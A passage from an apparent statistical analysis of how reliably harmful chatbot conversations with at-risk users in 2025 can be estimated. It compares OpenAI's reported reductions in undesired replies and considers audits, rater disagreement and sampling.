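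The same approach could combine types of harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent show signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. When the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, they found 39 percent fewer undesired replies about psychosis and similar problems, 52 percent fewer about self-harm, and 42 percent fewer about emotional reliance. Because these reductions are similar, a hierarchical model would predict a reduction of about 45 percent for a fourth subject, such as eating disorders.

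The automated tests suggest that improvement varies much more between subjects. Compared with the August version of GPT-5, undesired replies fell by 89 percent for psychosis and similar problems, 61 percent for self-harm and 94 percent for emotional reliance. The clinicians' comparison used a different baseline, so the two sets of figures need not match. But a model based on the automated tests would give much less weight to data on one subject when estimating another.

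### What new data would add

More news reports, an independent audit of real conversations, and figures from a second company could each improve the estimate of harmful conversations in 2025. The table shows approximately how much each would reduce the variance of the estimate's logarithm, using the illustrative ranges and assuming independent errors.

| New data | If tests represent ordinary use | If ordinary replies may be up to ten times better |
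|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many news reports | 1% | 3% |
| Audit of 500 at-risk ChatGPT conversations | 18% | 65% |
| A second company's figures | 33% | 13% |

More news reports would hardly improve the estimate. The AI Incident Database has six individual cases for 2025, or about 1.5 for every million estimated harmful conversations. Even if experts knew this reporting probability to within a factor of 10, which is optimistic, having 60 cases instead of six would reduce the estimate's variance by only 1 to 3 percent.

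The figure for the second company assumes that Google measures both shares for its chatbot Gemini the way OpenAI does. It also assumes that Gemini accounts for half of the use outside ChatGPT, that the two chatbots' true shares at risk differ by no more than a factor of 1.5, and that the two companies' measurement errors are independent. Gemini's share at risk would then be a second, less direct measurement of ChatGPT's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both companies used similar classifiers, the reduction would fall from 33 to 20 percent, or from 13 to 8 percent in the last column.

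The audit is less useful than the second company's figures if the test results represent ordinary use, but far more useful if they may not. OpenAI's warning suggests they may not, so the audit should probably come first. It would directly measure the share of undesired replies in real conversations, making the gap parameter unnecessary. If the test results may not represent ordinary use, the audit would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 4.4 to 2.4.

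But the auditors cannot just draw 500 conversations at random from all of ChatGPT's. If 0.15 percent of conversations were at risk, that sample would contain fewer than one on average, and finding 500 would take a sample of about 330,000. Companies can handle samples of this size. For a study in April 2025, Anthropic drew about 4.5 million random Claude conversations and had software label them, after checking the labels against human judgements on public chats. The auditors could instead use a classifier to find likely at-risk conversations and draw 500 at random from those. This would show how many of the flags were correct, but little about the people the classifier had missed.

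The raters' mistakes would also distort the estimate. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed on whether a reply was undesired in only 71 to 77 percent of cases. If two raters agree 74 percent of the time, and each makes mistakes independently and at the same rate on undesired and acceptable replies, each is wrong about 15 percent of the time. If 10 percent of replies were really undesired, a single rater would then report about 22 percent. A majority vote of three raters would lower this to 15 percent, which is still too high. Agreement may be better on ordinary conversations than on the difficult ones the clinicians judged, but the auditors would need to measure it and correct the estimate accordingly.

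Existing work comes close to such an audit but does not replace it. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared published safety tests with an audit of more than 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot to find out how well the tests matched real use. But Slingshot AI, which owns the chatbot, was involved in the study, so the audit was not independent. For the Transluce evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and passed on anonymised patterns, which made the simulated users more realistic. Transluce did not receive the conversations, so it could not measure how often real replies were harmful.

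Outside tests can still find specific failures. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and received no parental alerts. This result is useful to parents and OpenAI, but it does not measure the share of undesired replies in ordinary use.

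The best data also depend on the question. Knowing the share of Gemini users who are at risk would improve the estimated number of harmful conversations, but not the estimate of harm per at-risk conversation, because that share cancels out of the calculation. To measure the trend, auditors would need at-risk conversations from both years. If undesired replies fell from 60 to 33 percent, auditors could use 500 conversations from each year to measure the change to within a factor of 1.15, enough to distinguish it from the much smaller fall that the clinicians' comparison implies. If the true shares of undesired replies were ten times lower, the same sample would leave the change uncertain by a factor of 1.8, and the audit might not show whether the replies had improved.
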